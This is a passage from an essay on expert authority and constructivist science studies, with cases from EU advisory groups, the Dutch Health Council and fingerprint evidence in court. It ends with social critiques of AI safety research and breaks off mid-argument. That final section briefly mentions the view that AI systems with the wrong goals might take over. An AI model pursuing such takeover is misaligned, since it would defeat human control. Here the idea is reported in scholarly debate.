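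In a dispute about energy forecasts in the early 1980s, criticism worked, but only just. Wynne was then at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. The institute had published a two-volume study, *Energy in a Finite World*, which used simulation models with hundreds of parameters. Wynne summarises its message as "we need nuclear power", repeated three times. Bill Keepin, a former member of the institute's energy group, worked out that the models contributed nothing to the results, which anyone could get from the input assumptions with a pocket calculator. Keepin and Wynne presented this at a seminar attended by the energy group and invited corrections.

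The Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks had been citing the study to persuade the Reagan administration not to close the institute. He told Wynne that he would send the paper to colleagues in the field, and that Wynne would be in big trouble if they found mistakes. They found none, and Brooks backed the critics, who published in *Nature* in 1984. This is Wynne's own account of a dispute he won, so it calls for some caution. If it is accurate, the institute had a venue for criticism, but acceptance of the criticism depended a lot on Brooks's integrity in backing it against his own interests. By then the study had already influenced policy. Keepin and Wynne could persuade people without asking them to trust a sociologist, because other modellers could check their work.

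Longino's conditions apply to philosophers and sociologists as easily as to chemists, so her account can meet its own standard. STS has not always met it. Labinger complained that practising scientists, who could have criticised the research about them, took almost no part in it. The committee could do better by sending its draft to the assessors and an outside toxicologist, then printing their objections along with the changes it made. But such criticism gives the committee little political legitimacy. The residents would need an argument or evidence to be heard in a toxicology seminar, but they have a right to be heard about the legal limit without either.

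### Procedures that answer to the public

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisers to American regulators, Jasanoff distinguished regulatory science from research science. Researchers can leave a question open for years, but regulators have deadlines, often rely on manufacturers' unpublished studies, and may have to defend their conclusions in court. If the ministry held every assessment to the standards of a research journal, it would hardly ever decide anything. Jasanoff wants regulators to aim for "serviceable truths", which she defines in *Back from the Brink*, in Issues in Science and Technology, as "robust statements about the condition of the world" that scientists and the wider society accept firmly enough for governments to act on them.

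Expert advice depends on society partly because evidence alone does not settle how much evidence is enough. A response to Jasanoff in Issues in Science and Technology's *Returning from the Brink* calls setting the threshold for treating a claim as a policy-relevant fact a value-laden decision. Suppose the minister thinks that failing to restrict a hazardous solvent is three times as bad as restricting a harmless one. She should then restrict a solvent whenever the probability that it is hazardous is above 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. If she thinks the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. After the assessors' endorsement the probability is 0.43, so two ministers who agree about all the toxicology could reach opposite decisions. The assessors' training does not qualify them to judge how much worse one error is than the other.

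Wynne finds such choices in the work of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses GM crops under terms of reference that the European Commission sets. EFSA compared GM crops with ordinary intensive farming. Wynne says that a crop that looks no worse than this might look needlessly damaging beside more ecological farming. EFSA also treated the European Union as a single environment, though growing conditions in Finland differ from those in Greece. If Wynne chaired an EFSA panel, he would point out these choices so that the Commission had to defend them in public. He does not think STS researchers have any authority to make the choices themselves.

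This seems a sensible limit, and the committee can work within it. The committee can say that the margin contains a choice about caution, show where the choice enters the calculation, and leave the minister to defend or change it. The minister can check all of this without trusting the committee. The same goes for the factor that assessors use to translate harm in rats into harm in people. When the evidence does not settle its true value, somebody has to choose a provisional figure. Wynne notes that the US National Research Council recognised the need for policy choices of this kind in 1983.

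Jasanoff goes further than Wynne's advice to the panels, arguing in *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America* (2022) that making credible facts for policy takes the same legitimating moves as credible politics, such as respecting diverse standpoints. This may be true of credibility, but people can find false claims credible. Jasanoff's *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation* describes an example, *People v. Marx* (1975), in which a Californian court admitted evidence that matched bite marks on a victim to a suspect, although no established science of bite-mark identification existed. The court was impressed that the experts had used X-rays, models and microscopy to produce results it could verify for itself. In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reported that bite-mark analysis fell far short of scientific validity.

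The court had followed a public procedure in which the other side could object, but it had no measurement of how often such experts were wrong. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the expert's technique had been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate was, and whether it was generally accepted. Jasanoff doubts that any such list can separate good expertise from bad, because lawyers and witnesses construct expert evidence during a case. She may be right about the list as a whole, but an error rate is close to what the minister needs for her likelihood ratio. A procedure adds epistemic authority when it brings out information like this, though one that only makes people feel consulted may still add legitimacy.

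In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff suggests that modest assessments focus on framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. The committee could turn each of these into a question for the ministry. Why does the form cover livers but not whether a safer solvent exists? Which workers would a mistake hurt most? Who profits from the solvent, and who breathes it? How will the ministry find out if it was wrong? The last question would improve later assessments as well as how people receive them.

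An account that demands accountability from experts should also demand it from the people who design the procedures. Chilvers and Kearnes (2019) recommend that organisers of public participation examine their own framings and the effects of what they do. Sudall (2022), in *Constructive Critique*, complains that some scholars claim citizens' ways of knowing are interchangeable with experts', and then correct citizens who misunderstand terms such as "co-production". This is a polemic, and Wynne, for one, rejects the view that Sudall attacks, but anyone who did hold it would have no answer to his complaint. The committee should at least disclose that the ministry commissioned its study and chose the question, since the residents might have asked a different one.

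### Turner's worry about expert power

The philosopher Stephen Turner asked in *What Is the Problem with Experts?* (2001) how expert power fits into a democracy. Citizens can hardly hold a government to account for decisions they cannot judge. A liberal state is also meant to be neutral between its citizens' opinions, yet it funds and acts on the opinions of experts, much as other states have favoured a church. Turner does not conclude that democracies should do without experts. He sorts experts by how they come to be accepted. As Collins and Evans summarise him, physicists have authority across society because everyone believes physics works, while theologians have it only among their adherents. Other experts depend on a government department or professional agency to supply them with an audience.

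The STS committee looks uncomfortably like this last group. The ministry hired it and is the main reader of its report, while taxpayers fund it and mostly don't know what it does. More public participation does not remove the problem, because another unelected expert has to choose the members of a citizens' panel and write its briefing papers. Self-examination of the kind Chilvers and Kearnes recommend may improve these experts' work, but it does not make them answerable to anyone else.

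Turner's example of physics suggests a partial answer. Most people cannot follow a proof in electrodynamics, but they can see that the lights come on. A published count of the ministry's false alarms and missed hazards would let outsiders judge its assessors in the same way, and the committee could publish a similar record of the faults it has reported. Citizens would still not understand the toxicology, but they would have a reason to accept or reject the experts' power that did not depend on the experts' assurances.

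Public rejection of experts is easy to exaggerate. Reed and Reed (2022), in *Expert Authority in Crisis*, describe an emerging consensus that expert authority is in trouble. But *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025) surveyed nearly 72,000 people and found that in most countries most people trust scientists. About 78 per cent thought scientists were qualified, but only 42 per cent thought they paid attention to other people's views. This gap fits Wynne's view that public complaints are often not about competence. However, the survey asked about scientists in general, who may be trusted more than the assessors of a particular solvent. It also measured whether people trust scientists, not whether they should, so a high score would not show that a ministry with a bad record deserves trust.

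The accounts are compatible. The minister could let residents and manufacturers help set the question and the threshold, and she could look for people with the relevant skill, certified or not, to answer the question. She could then defer to their answer to the extent that critics with different assumptions have tried and failed to refute it.

| Basis of authority | Does it supply epistemic authority? | Does it supply political legitimacy? | Does it meet its own standard? | What should the committee do? |
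|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill (Collins and Evans) | Yes, where practice exposes mistakes | Little; citizens' rights are separate | Mostly, but it rests on a choice of values | Report how far experts agree, and find overlooked ones |
| Criticism (Longino, Oreskes) | Yes, if the critics differ enough from those they criticise | Little; a hearing is not a vote | It can, if STS lets scientists criticise its work | Publish objections to its draft and what it changed |
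| Accountable procedure (Jasanoff) | Only if the procedure uncovers errors | Yes, if those affected help to set the question | Only if the designers of procedures are accountable too | Show where value choices enter, and disclose who set its own question |

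## Three cases: a European expert group, the Dutch Health Council and a court witness

The committee and its ministry are invented, so it was easy to make them act sensibly, but real constructivists have advised governments and testified in court. In 2007, a group composed largely of STS scholars told the European Commission that it used experts in the wrong way. Three Dutch researchers studied their country's Health Council from the inside and defended its secrecy. In 2001, a judge in New York had to decide whether a scholar trained in STS could testify as an expert about fingerprints. In each case, people who criticised the usual picture of expert authority also claimed some authority of their own, and it is not obvious that they can consistently do both.

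### An expert group's complaint about experts

The Commission's research directorate wanted to know why relations between science and the public had become uneasy, and what to do about it. Brian Wynne chaired the group it appointed, and Ulrike Felt, the rapporteur, did much of the writing. Sheila Jasanoff, Michel Callon and Andy Stirling were members, as were people from public interest and labour organisations. The group met five times from July 2005, for about two days each time.

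*Taking European Knowledge Society Seriously* (Felt, Wynne and colleagues, 2007) starts by disputing that Europeans have a general mistrust of science. It finds that people rely on most science without thinking about it, but object to particular things such as GM crops. The group thinks officials help cause the unease by habitually attributing these objections to ignorance.

They mainly criticize a picture of policy in which experts first discover the objective truth, the right policy follows from that truth, and citizens join in afterwards. They trace its official form to the US National Research Council's 1983 study, known as the Red Book, which divided regulation into a risk assessment stage, in which scientists establish the facts, and a risk management stage, in which officials bring in costs, ethics and values. European regulators of chemicals, medicines, food and nuclear power adopted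 much the same division.

The group objects that values enter at the first stage too. Assessors must first decide whether to measure health by deaths, injuries or quality of life, and how much future generations count. Officials who approve a nuclear plant because it will kill only one in every million people exposed per year have already decided that only human lives matter, and that nobody needs to compare the plant with other sources of electricity. When Shell wanted to dump the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, on the Atlantic floor, the dispute was also about the 400 or more other rigs that might follow it, which an accurate calculation for one rig did not address.

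Felt and colleagues also separate five conditions that officials tend to call "uncertainty". Under *risk*, people know what could go wrong and how probable it is. Under *uncertainty* in the strict sense, they know the possible harms but not the probabilities. Under *ambiguity*, they disagree about what counts as harm. Under *ignorance*, they do not know everything that could go wrong. Under *indeterminacy*, what will happen depends partly on what people choose to do, and what they know depends partly on what they have already committed themselves to. Ordinary risk assessment suits only the first condition. A minister still has to act on some probability, as a Bayesian will point out, but she can present the number as her own judgement instead of crediting it to the toxicologists.

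The group made seventeen recommendations, of which these are the main ones:

- Regulators should ask what social benefit a new product brings, as well as whether it works and whether it harms people or the environment.
- They should apply precaution while they assess risks, and not only when they decide what to do about them. The Commission should revise its 2000 communication on the precautionary principle to say so.
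- They should let the public deliberate about the questions that risk assessors are to answer.
- Scientific advisory bodies should give "plural and conditional" advice, stating the conditions under which a recommendation holds and what the alternatives are.
- Authorities should document uncertainties and disagreements, as EU rules already require, and outsiders should audit whether they do.
- Ethics committees should deliberate openly and stop behaving like experts who discover the right answer.
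- The EU should help citizens' groups to do and commission research, perhaps through a new Community Research Council.

### Does the group break its own rules?

The European expert group criticises experts who announce how things are, but it does the same. Its members write that "STS research has found" that officials can no longer separate science that drives innovation from science that protects people from it, because people who seem to object to a risk are often objecting to the innovation's purpose. They later complain that institutions have resisted research findings about institutional behaviour. An official could answer that the group is also presenting its findings as objective truth and expecting him to adjust his policy to them.

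The joke fails because the group does not deny that experts find things out. In a footnote, Felt and colleagues wish that people would abandon the "persistent fallacy" that social construction leaves nature no part in making knowledge. They present precaution as a result of taking risk science seriously. They do deny that a finding settles a policy by itself, and that anyone arrives at findings without first choosing a question. They can accept both points about their own work. The Commission asked them a question, and they changed it and said so. They also end by leaving it to European democracy to decide how far to follow them. In the terms of the self-undermining objection, they hold the mild version of premise (1), on which evidence and social processes both count, and they have no reason to accept premise (2).

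Their fourth recommendation creates a more awkward conflict. They want *all* EU scientific advisory bodies to give plural and conditional advice, partly because committees tend to suppress dissent, but their own advice is mostly neither. They allow a working group to relax some of the precautionary measures, and they propose trying out new institutions on a small scale first. But they never set out two or three rival packages of reform and say what one would have to believe to prefer each.

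Wynne writes in the preface that everyone in the European expert group could endorse the report except the philosopher Isabelle Stengers. He thanks her for her contributions but gives no reason for her decision. He does mention that the members disagreed about strategy. Some wanted quick influence, while others, including Wynne, preferred to wait longer for it than to obscure the difficulties. The group wants the European Food Safety Authority held to a rule that already covers unresolved differences of scientific opinion with national authorities, under which the two bodies must publish a joint document explaining what they disagree about. A similar page from Wynne and Stengers would have helped readers decide how far to trust the rest of the report. Her refusal alone is not much evidence against it, since people decline to sign things for many reasons.

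Some of the group's claims require more trust from readers than others. Anyone can check the claim that Europeans do not mistrust science in general against opinion surveys, and it agrees with the international survey by Cologna and colleagues. The claim that institutional behaviour causes much of the unease is harder to check, because it rests on case studies that take years to do. Some of the concepts also come from the group's own members. For indeterminacy, the group cites only works by three of them, Jasanoff, Wynne and Stirling. One would expect this if the Commission had appointed the leading people in the field, but it also means that the report adds little independent support to what those three had already argued.

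### One idea, two reports

In *European Experiments*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann shows how far this kind of dependence can go. He was rapporteur of an earlier Commission group, which reported in 2004 on the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The group had to find a "European" approach to a subject on which Americans had already published a very bold report.

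Nordmann traces part of his expert group's 2004 report to a contrast Jasanoff drew in 2002 between her modest "technologies of humility" and "technologies of hubris", predictive methods that overstate what people know about risks. A colleague summarised her argument at a conference in Darmstadt in 2003, where Nordmann and two of the Commission officials who would look after his group were in the audience. He put the contrast into a paper for the group, whose report then presented modesty about prediction as characteristically European. In 2007, another group, which included Jasanoff, cited that report as an example of "collective experimentation", the group's term for innovation that many people outside the big laboratories try out and adjust together. Nordmann describes this as a self-fulfilling feedback loop between science studies and European policy.

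An official who came across the same idea in 2004 and again in 2007 might easily have counted this as two endorsements. The second endorsement probably added little on this point by Elga's test of independence, although the two groups had mostly different members. This does not make humility a bad idea, and Nordmann does not say that it is. He is frank about his own part in spreading it.

Nordmann also worries about what a public body can safely say. Felt and colleagues argue that companies now test many technologies out in the world, because no laboratory could contain them, so everyone is both a guinea pig and a potential designer of the experiment. Nordmann asks who would want to tell the European public that. The group even proclaimed a programme of "slow innovation", modelled on slow food, to a Commission committed to making Europe the most competitive knowledge economy in the world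 by 2010. Nordmann also quotes the philosopher Petra Gehring, who complained that the report replaces human beings as objects of government with a world of participating citizens. This is a fair complaint on behalf of people who have no time to participate, though the group did warn against imagining a public eager to take part.

Wynne defended the report at a seminar in Milan in February 2008, and the Bassetti Foundation published an account of the discussion. He argued, much as he had against Collins and Evans, that more data will not answer citizens' questions about who is in charge of a technology and who benefits. One participant objected that trust and competence do not necessarily go together. Others feared that an honest debate about social ends would only reveal irreconcilable views of life and the common good, and others that talk of expert judgement distracts from economic power.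 In reply, Wynne proposed rituals of public hearing modelled on the courts, such as the British inquiry of the 1970s into nuclear reprocessing at Windscale, in which opponents can confront each other without having to agree. This addresses political legitimacy, since a good hearing can reconcile the losers to a decision without showing that the plant is safe.

### What the Commission did with it

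The Commission published the report with a notice that the views in it were not official. The group had predicted that policy makers would not welcome most of the recommendations because they asked for too much change. It is easier to trace what happened to the group's members and vocabulary than to find a recommendation that became law. The Commission set up another expert group on science in society, chaired by Karen Siune, who had been a member of the 2007 group. The new group reported in *Challenging Futures of Science in Society*, by Siune, Markus and Calloni. *Future Directions for Scientific Advice in Europe* (2015), a collection from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, has chapters by Felt and by Stirling.

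The EU later promoted "responsible research and innovation", an effort to build public values into research from the start, in which STS scholars took a large part. In *Commitment Issues in STS*, Haugland and Myklebust treat it as a rare chance to see how those scholars judge their own principles once an institution has adopted them. They quote Irwin's warning that working to facilitate innovation "risks heavy compromises and co-option". The Commission went on consulting constructivists, which shows that they had not lost their own standing as experts by criticising experts, but not that the Commission took their advice. A cynic would say that a body can absorb its critics by appointing them, and the record so far gives this view some support.

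### The Dutch Health Council and its closed doors

The Health Council of the Netherlands has advised the Dutch government on the state of scientific knowledge about public health since 1902. For each question, it forms a committee, mostly of professors from Dutch universities, supported by a staff of about forty scientists. Wiebe Bijker, a physicist who became a sociologist, studied the Council with Roland Bal and Ruud Hendriks, and they published the results in English as *The Paradox of Scientific Authority* (2009). *Technoscientific Dialogues* (Bijker, Volonté and Grasseni, 2010) reproduces a lecture by Bijker on the study, with two comments.

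The paradox is that governments ask for scientific advice most urgently in the cases where people question the authority of science most thoroughly. In Bijker's broader version, science and technology run through everything in modern societies, yet a Dutch member of parliament can receive a scientific report and within a day call it just one opinion and ask for another. His evidence for the decline of authority is a handful of such episodes, and surveys of public trust suggest a less dramatic picture. The narrower version doesn't depend on a general decline, because governments don't convene committees on settled questions such as whether smoking is bad for the lungs.

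In his lecture, Bijker sets out to defend scientific expertise on constructivist grounds. He knows that his own field seems to make scientific authority harder to justify, because it holds that people construct scientific knowledge socially, as they do religious and legal knowledge. But he says it is completely wrong to infer from this that governments have no reason to give scientists special attention.

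The Dutch Health Council had asked Bijker to measure its impact on Dutch society. The researchers planned to compare five successful reports with five failures, and asked the staff to name the Council's three greatest successes and three worst failures. Some reports appeared on both lists. Bijker admits that he had more or less hoped for this, because it let him argue that nobody could measure success and that he should observe the Council at work instead. This inference is too quick, because the staff's answers show only that they disagreed about what success was, and they may well have had influence in mind. Whether the Council's advice was correct is a separate question, which one could study by comparing old reports with what researchers learned later. Without such a comparison, the study can explain how the Council keeps its authority but can't establish whether the Council deserves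 it.

Bijker observed a division between front stage and backstage, which he compares to a restaurant where diners see the menu and the plate but seldom want to see the kitchen. The public sees a handsome report in the language of science. Backstage, the Council's staff choose whom to invite and whom to leave out, and work with the committee to word its conclusions so that a minister can use them. Sociologists call the effort to separate science from policy "boundary work". Bijker adds that after drawing the boundary, the Council has to organise exchanges between the two sides. Cristina Grasseni, in her comment, lists some of the Council's skills: it helps to define the issue, "lands" its reports with the right audience, and "repairs" misreadings afterwards.

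Bijker thinks that the backstage has to stay confidential so that scientists can have a real argument about what the evidence means for policy. Confidentiality lets a professor change her mind without having to explain herself to a newspaper, and it prevents a manufacturer from identifying and pressuring the one member who doubted his product. In his comment, the sociologist Paolo Volonté concludes that science can serve democracy only through an undemocratic space. He notes that Bijker, who argued in the 1990s for involving citizens in decisions about technology, now adds that they should stay out of the backstage.

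### Pig organs and the limits of a scientific council

Xenotransplantation, the use of living animal cells, tissues or organs in human patients, was one of the subjects on which the Council could not keep to its official role as an informant that stays out of politics. Surgeons hoped that pigs could make up for the shortage of human donors, but an unknown infection might pass from the pig to the patient and then to people who had never agreed to take the risk. When the Council reported on the subject in 1998, virologists did not know enough about pig viruses. A committee that kept to the state of scientific knowledge also could not say whether a dying patient's chance of a kidney justified a small and unmeasured risk to everybody else, or whether people may breed animals for the purpose. Grasseni cites the debate as a case in which the Council acted as a participant with a position of its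 own.

In the making of European rules, a scientific body crossed that line without noticing. According to Felt and colleagues, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe voted unanimously in 1999 for a moratorium on clinical trials as a precaution. By 2003, a new recommendation allowed transplants under strict controls on patients and their relatives. A scientific committee of the European Commission had already accepted that such controls might mean suspending some of these people's fundamental rights. Its members presumably knew a great deal about infection, but that did not qualify them to decide which rights a patient may lose.

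Bijker sorts such questions into four kinds, using nanotechnology as his example. In *simple* cases, such as asbestos, scientists know enough to write the rules, and he wants no lay people involved: "I trust scientists to do a proper job". In *complex* cases, scientists from industry and from groups like Greenpeace should join the university professors. In *uncertain* cases, such as the toxicity of gold and silver at very small scales, stakeholders should take part as well. In *ambiguous* cases, where people disagree about the kind of society they want, citizens have to be included. Xenotransplantation would surely count as uncertain, and probably as ambiguous.

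The scheme depends on sorting the cases correctly, and Bijker gives that task to a broad committee of scientists, stakeholders and representatives of the public. But calling a case simple means saying that scientists know enough about it, and the lay members will mostly have to take the scientists' word for that. Asbestos, Bijker's own example, shows how this can go wrong. Felt and colleagues use it to illustrate how vested interests can hold back attention to a hazard for years. During those years, respectable people could have told a sorting committee that asbestos was a simple case and harmless.

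Bijker also had to exercise this kind of judgement himself, as vice-chair of a committee that ran a Dutch public dialogue on nanotechnology. The committee had 4.5 million euros to give to projects that anyone could propose, including churches, trade unions and schools. It did not want to control what people said, but it had about twice as many proposals as it could fund, so it had to choose. When it came across information that it thought was really wrong, it asked another expert for contrasting evidence, which shows that a constructivist who organises a debate still needs a view about which statements are false.

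### Does exposure weaken the Council?

There is little sign that Bijker and his colleagues damaged the Council's authority by describing its backstage in a book, as they would have if that authority depended on people not looking there. The Dutch edition came out at the Council's centenary in 2002, where the Queen received a copy, and Bijker says the Council's leaders, who had been unsure about the plan, were very happy with the results. Their happiness is weak evidence about whether readers trusted the Council less, which nobody seems to have measured.

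The restaurant comparison suggests why the damage was small. A restaurant suffers when diners learn about rats in the kitchen, not when they learn that cooks made their dinner. The researchers reported that scientists choose words, pick colleagues and think about ministers, which surprises only people who had not considered how committees produce advice. As far as the study shows, these social causes would not have led the committees to the same conclusions if the evidence had been different. A book showing that a manufacturer had chosen a committee's members would have done more damage.

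Volonté helps to explain why the backstage might produce decent advice. Scientists follow the public rules of method even when this puts them at a considerable disadvantage, so he doubts that the front stage is only a disguise. The front stage constrains what happens backstage. A committee member who knows that the published report must defend each claim with evidence has a reason to drop the claims she cannot defend, however strongly she feels about them in private.

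Still, health inspectors check restaurant kitchens on behalf of the diners, whereas the Council had only its sociologists, who did not check whether the advice was right. Bijker and the 2007 group differ on closed meetings. The group wanted advisory bodies to reveal their disagreements because committees suppress dissent, and a closed room makes that easier to do and harder to detect. A closed room also fails to meet Longino's demand for public venues. The two positions can be partly combined if a committee argues in private and then publishes the main disagreement and the conditions attached to each option, without saying who held which view. The 2007 group's own practice was much closer to the Health Council's than to what it recommended. It argued in private, in meetings that Wynne describes as intense and often difficult, and then published a single text.

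### Simon Cole and the fingerprint examiners

A constructivist faces a harsher test in court, where the other side has an incentive to attack her. In *People v. Hyatt* (2001), a New York trial, the defence offered testimony from Simon Cole against the prosecution's fingerprint evidence. Cole had a doctorate in STS from Cornell and had just published *Suspect Identities*, a history of fingerprinting. Michael Lynch and Cole describe the case in *Science and Technology Studies on Trial* (2005).

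Examiners at the time commonly testified that a print from a crime scene came from the defendant and nobody else, and some claimed that their method had an error rate of zero. Cole's main objection was that even if no two people have the same fingerprints, an examiner may still be unable to tell two people apart from a smudged fragment. Nobody had properly measured how often examiners make mistakes. This was a selective critique, and it would have made as much sense coming from a statistician who had never heard of the strong programme.

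New York courts followed the rule in *Frye v. United States* (1923), which admits scientific evidence if the relevant field generally accepts it. The result depends largely on who belongs to the field. If only fingerprint examiners do, fingerprinting passes, just as astrology would pass if astrologers were the field. A crude constructivist, who thinks being scientific is only a matter of what institutions accept, would have been a good witness for the prosecution. Courts had accepted fingerprinting for most of a century, so on that view it was fully scientific. Cole needed the ordinary distinction between whether people accept a method and whether it works.

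The prosecution shifted the hearing from the examiners' expertise to Cole's. He was not a fingerprint examiner and did not claim to be one. He was not a natural scientist either, and few judges had heard of his field. In Collins and Evans's terms, he had interactional expertise in fingerprinting and contributory expertise in the study of how such practices win acceptance. The judge excluded his testimony, calling it "junk science", and allowed the fingerprint evidence.

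Cole (2007), in *Where the Rubber Meets the Road*, explains why he thinks his field, STS, can help courts. STS tries to give empirically accurate accounts of how people make scientific and technical knowledge, and courts need to know how people made the evidence in front of them. This modest claim is consistent with what he said about fingerprints, since he asked examiners for evidence of accuracy and claimed to offer accurate evidence himself. The prosecution was entitled to ask him for the same kind of support. For example, it could have asked whether he had overlooked a study of examiners' errors, and shown the court any such study.

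Cole also criticises the way courts sort experts, and his criticism applies to his own case. Reliability is a matter of degree, but a judge has to rule testimony in or out. The law therefore treats evidence just above the line like excellent evidence and excludes evidence just below it. The phrase "junk science", popularised by the lawyer Peter Huber, suggests that this line is easy to see. Cole points out that a charlatan is by definition somebody who *looks* trustworthy, while a real expert may be awkward and unpolished. Judges screen experts because they fear that jurors cannot tell the two apart, but Cole doubts whether judges are better at it. In *Hyatt*, the court could have admitted both sides and let the prosecution cross-examine Cole in front of the jury.

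Other judges were less sure. In January 2002 Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Philadelphia, barred fingerprint examiners in another case from telling the jury that two prints matched. He reversed that ruling two months later.

### What the tests of fingerprinting found

In 2004, FBI examiners matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An independent examiner appointed by the court agreed. Spanish police then matched the print to an Algerian man, and the FBI apologised. The FBI's verifiers had known the first examiner's conclusion when they confirmed the match, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

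In 2009 the US National Research Council published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. Its committee of scientists, lawyers and forensic practitioners concluded that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with high certainty. The committee found claims of a zero error rate for fingerprints scientifically implausible, and judged the examiners' standard procedure too loosely specified to count as a validated method. These findings, published eight years after the ruling in *Hyatt*, were close to what Cole had wanted to tell the jury.

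Researchers then measured the errors. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners declared six false matches in some 4,000 comparisons of usable prints from different people, a rate of about 0.1 per cent. They wrongly ruled out 7.5 per cent of the true matches. In a 2014 study by the Miami-Dade police, the rate of false matches was about 3 per cent, although many of those may have been clerical errors. In the 2016 report that dismissed bite marks, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology concluded that fingerprint comparison was a valid method but probably had a higher false-match rate than jurors expected.

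The difference between these rates matters a good deal in court. In the 2011 study, examiners declared a match for roughly 60 per cent of the pairs that came from the same finger. With a false-match rate of 0.15 per cent (six in 4,000), the likelihood ratio of a declared match is 0.6/0.0015 = 400. If the other evidence gives a probability of 1 in 100 that the defendant left the print, the match raises it to about 80 per cent. With a false-match rate of 3 per cent and the same rate of true matches, the likelihood ratio is only 20, and the probability rises to about 17 per cent. Both probabilities are far from certainty, and the second is too low for a conviction. The volunteers knew that they were taking a test, so the error rate in an ordinary police laboratory may differ from both.

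Cole was right that nobody had measured the error rate and that the claims of infallibility had no basis. Anyone who had concluded from his critique that fingerprints were worthless would have been badly wrong, because the critique was only an undercutting defeater. The judge could have benefited from it without trusting Cole or having an opinion of STS. He could have asked the prosecution for its best study of examiners' errors, and he would have learned most of what he needed from the lack of a good answer.

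Steve Fuller, a philosopher and sociologist of science, gave a court much less to check. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover* (2005), he testified for a Pennsylvania school board that wanted biology pupils to hear about intelligent design, the view that some features of living things are the work of a designer. Fuller argued that intelligent design was minority science, and that the dominance of established biologists made it hard for it to attract recruits and get a fair hearing. Even if he is right that established scientists resist newcomers, they resist bad new theories as well as good ones, and probably resist the bad ones more, so their resistance was no evidence that this theory deserved a place in the classroom. Judge John Jones ruled that intelligent design was not science and that the board's policy was unconstitutional. He cited Fuller's own testimony that its supporters hoped to change the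 ground rules of science.

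## Social critiques of AI safety research, and whether they apply to the critics

Fingerprint examiners had testified in court for most of a century before Simon Cole asked for their error rate. AI safety researchers are facing similar questions much earlier, while governments are still getting used to asking for their advice. Critics have examined who funds the field, what its tests measure and which people's harms it considers, and some conclude that its claims deserve less trust. At least one researcher who disagrees with the sceptics has attributed their doubts to gaps in their reading.

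Researchers disagree about what AI safety covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) starts from the simple account that research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems, then points out that this fits badly with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly use "safety" more narrowly, for dangers from highly capable systems, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks and the loss of human control. According to *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), AI companies, government safety institutes and non-profit research groups now decide which risks to test for and which failures require action.

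Suppose an AI safety research group tests a new language model and warns a minister that the model gives dangerous help to people who want to make chemical weapons. She cannot repeat the test herself, so she needs to know whether any of the social critiques gives her a reason to discount the warning.

### Forums, prizes and funders

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its members are interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future) and risks to humanity's survival. The study analyses how the community recruits people and develops its ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasts about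 AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a university reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers from the same forums in her spare time. Her friends, career and beliefs about AI then all come from much the same source. Money also helped, including the large sums that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed to these causes in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt.

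Chemists also learn their beliefs from people who help them find jobs. The study deliberately excludes neighbouring communities such as AI ethics, so it cannot show that AI safety researchers depend on each other more than other researchers do. Ahmed and colleagues say that understanding the community's culture is crucial to evaluating its claims. As it stands, their argument is a global critique confined to one field, because it gives the minister the same reason to discount everything the community says. To justify discounting the chemical weapons warning in particular, they would have to show that the testers would probably have issued it even if the model had been harmless. It would be evidence of this if a funder renewed grants only after alarming results, or if many reassuring results had gone unpublished.

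The prizes offer a small test of whether money buys agreement. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's basic assumptions about AI. After the bankruptcy he added that the prizes would probably never be paid, and suggested that entrants try a contest run by Open Philanthropy, another large funder. Schukraft (2023), who announced the winners of that contest, reported that it received 135 submissions. He wrote in a forum comment that the winning entries were more sceptical about AI risk than Open Philanthropy was, which is not what we would expect if the contest rewarded agreement. He thought this unsurprising because the judges had been looking for the best challenges.

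He also wrote that the entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton". Under Longino's condition of uptake, it matters whether this was because the objections were weak or because the judges were hard to persuade.

Other evidence also suggests that AI safety researchers do not all think alike. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field. A community can also argue a great deal internally while hearing little from outside, which is the worry in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. The article suggests that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, safety researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but may also have lost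 some of its strengths.

### What a test score measures

Another line of criticism concerns the researchers' tests rather than their friends and funders. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating AI systems is a problem of measurement in social science. Nobody can observe a system's reasoning skill or harmfulness directly, and people disagree about what these terms mean, much as they disagree about what counts as democracy.

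Their framework has four levels. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a term. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition of what to look for. The *measurement instruments* are the procedures for finding it, and the *measurements* are the resulting scores. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much text demeaning social groups a model produces. She first chooses the groups and defines demeaning text by a set of patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal. Then she writes guidelines for annotators, who count each instance of the patterns, and the total is the model's score.

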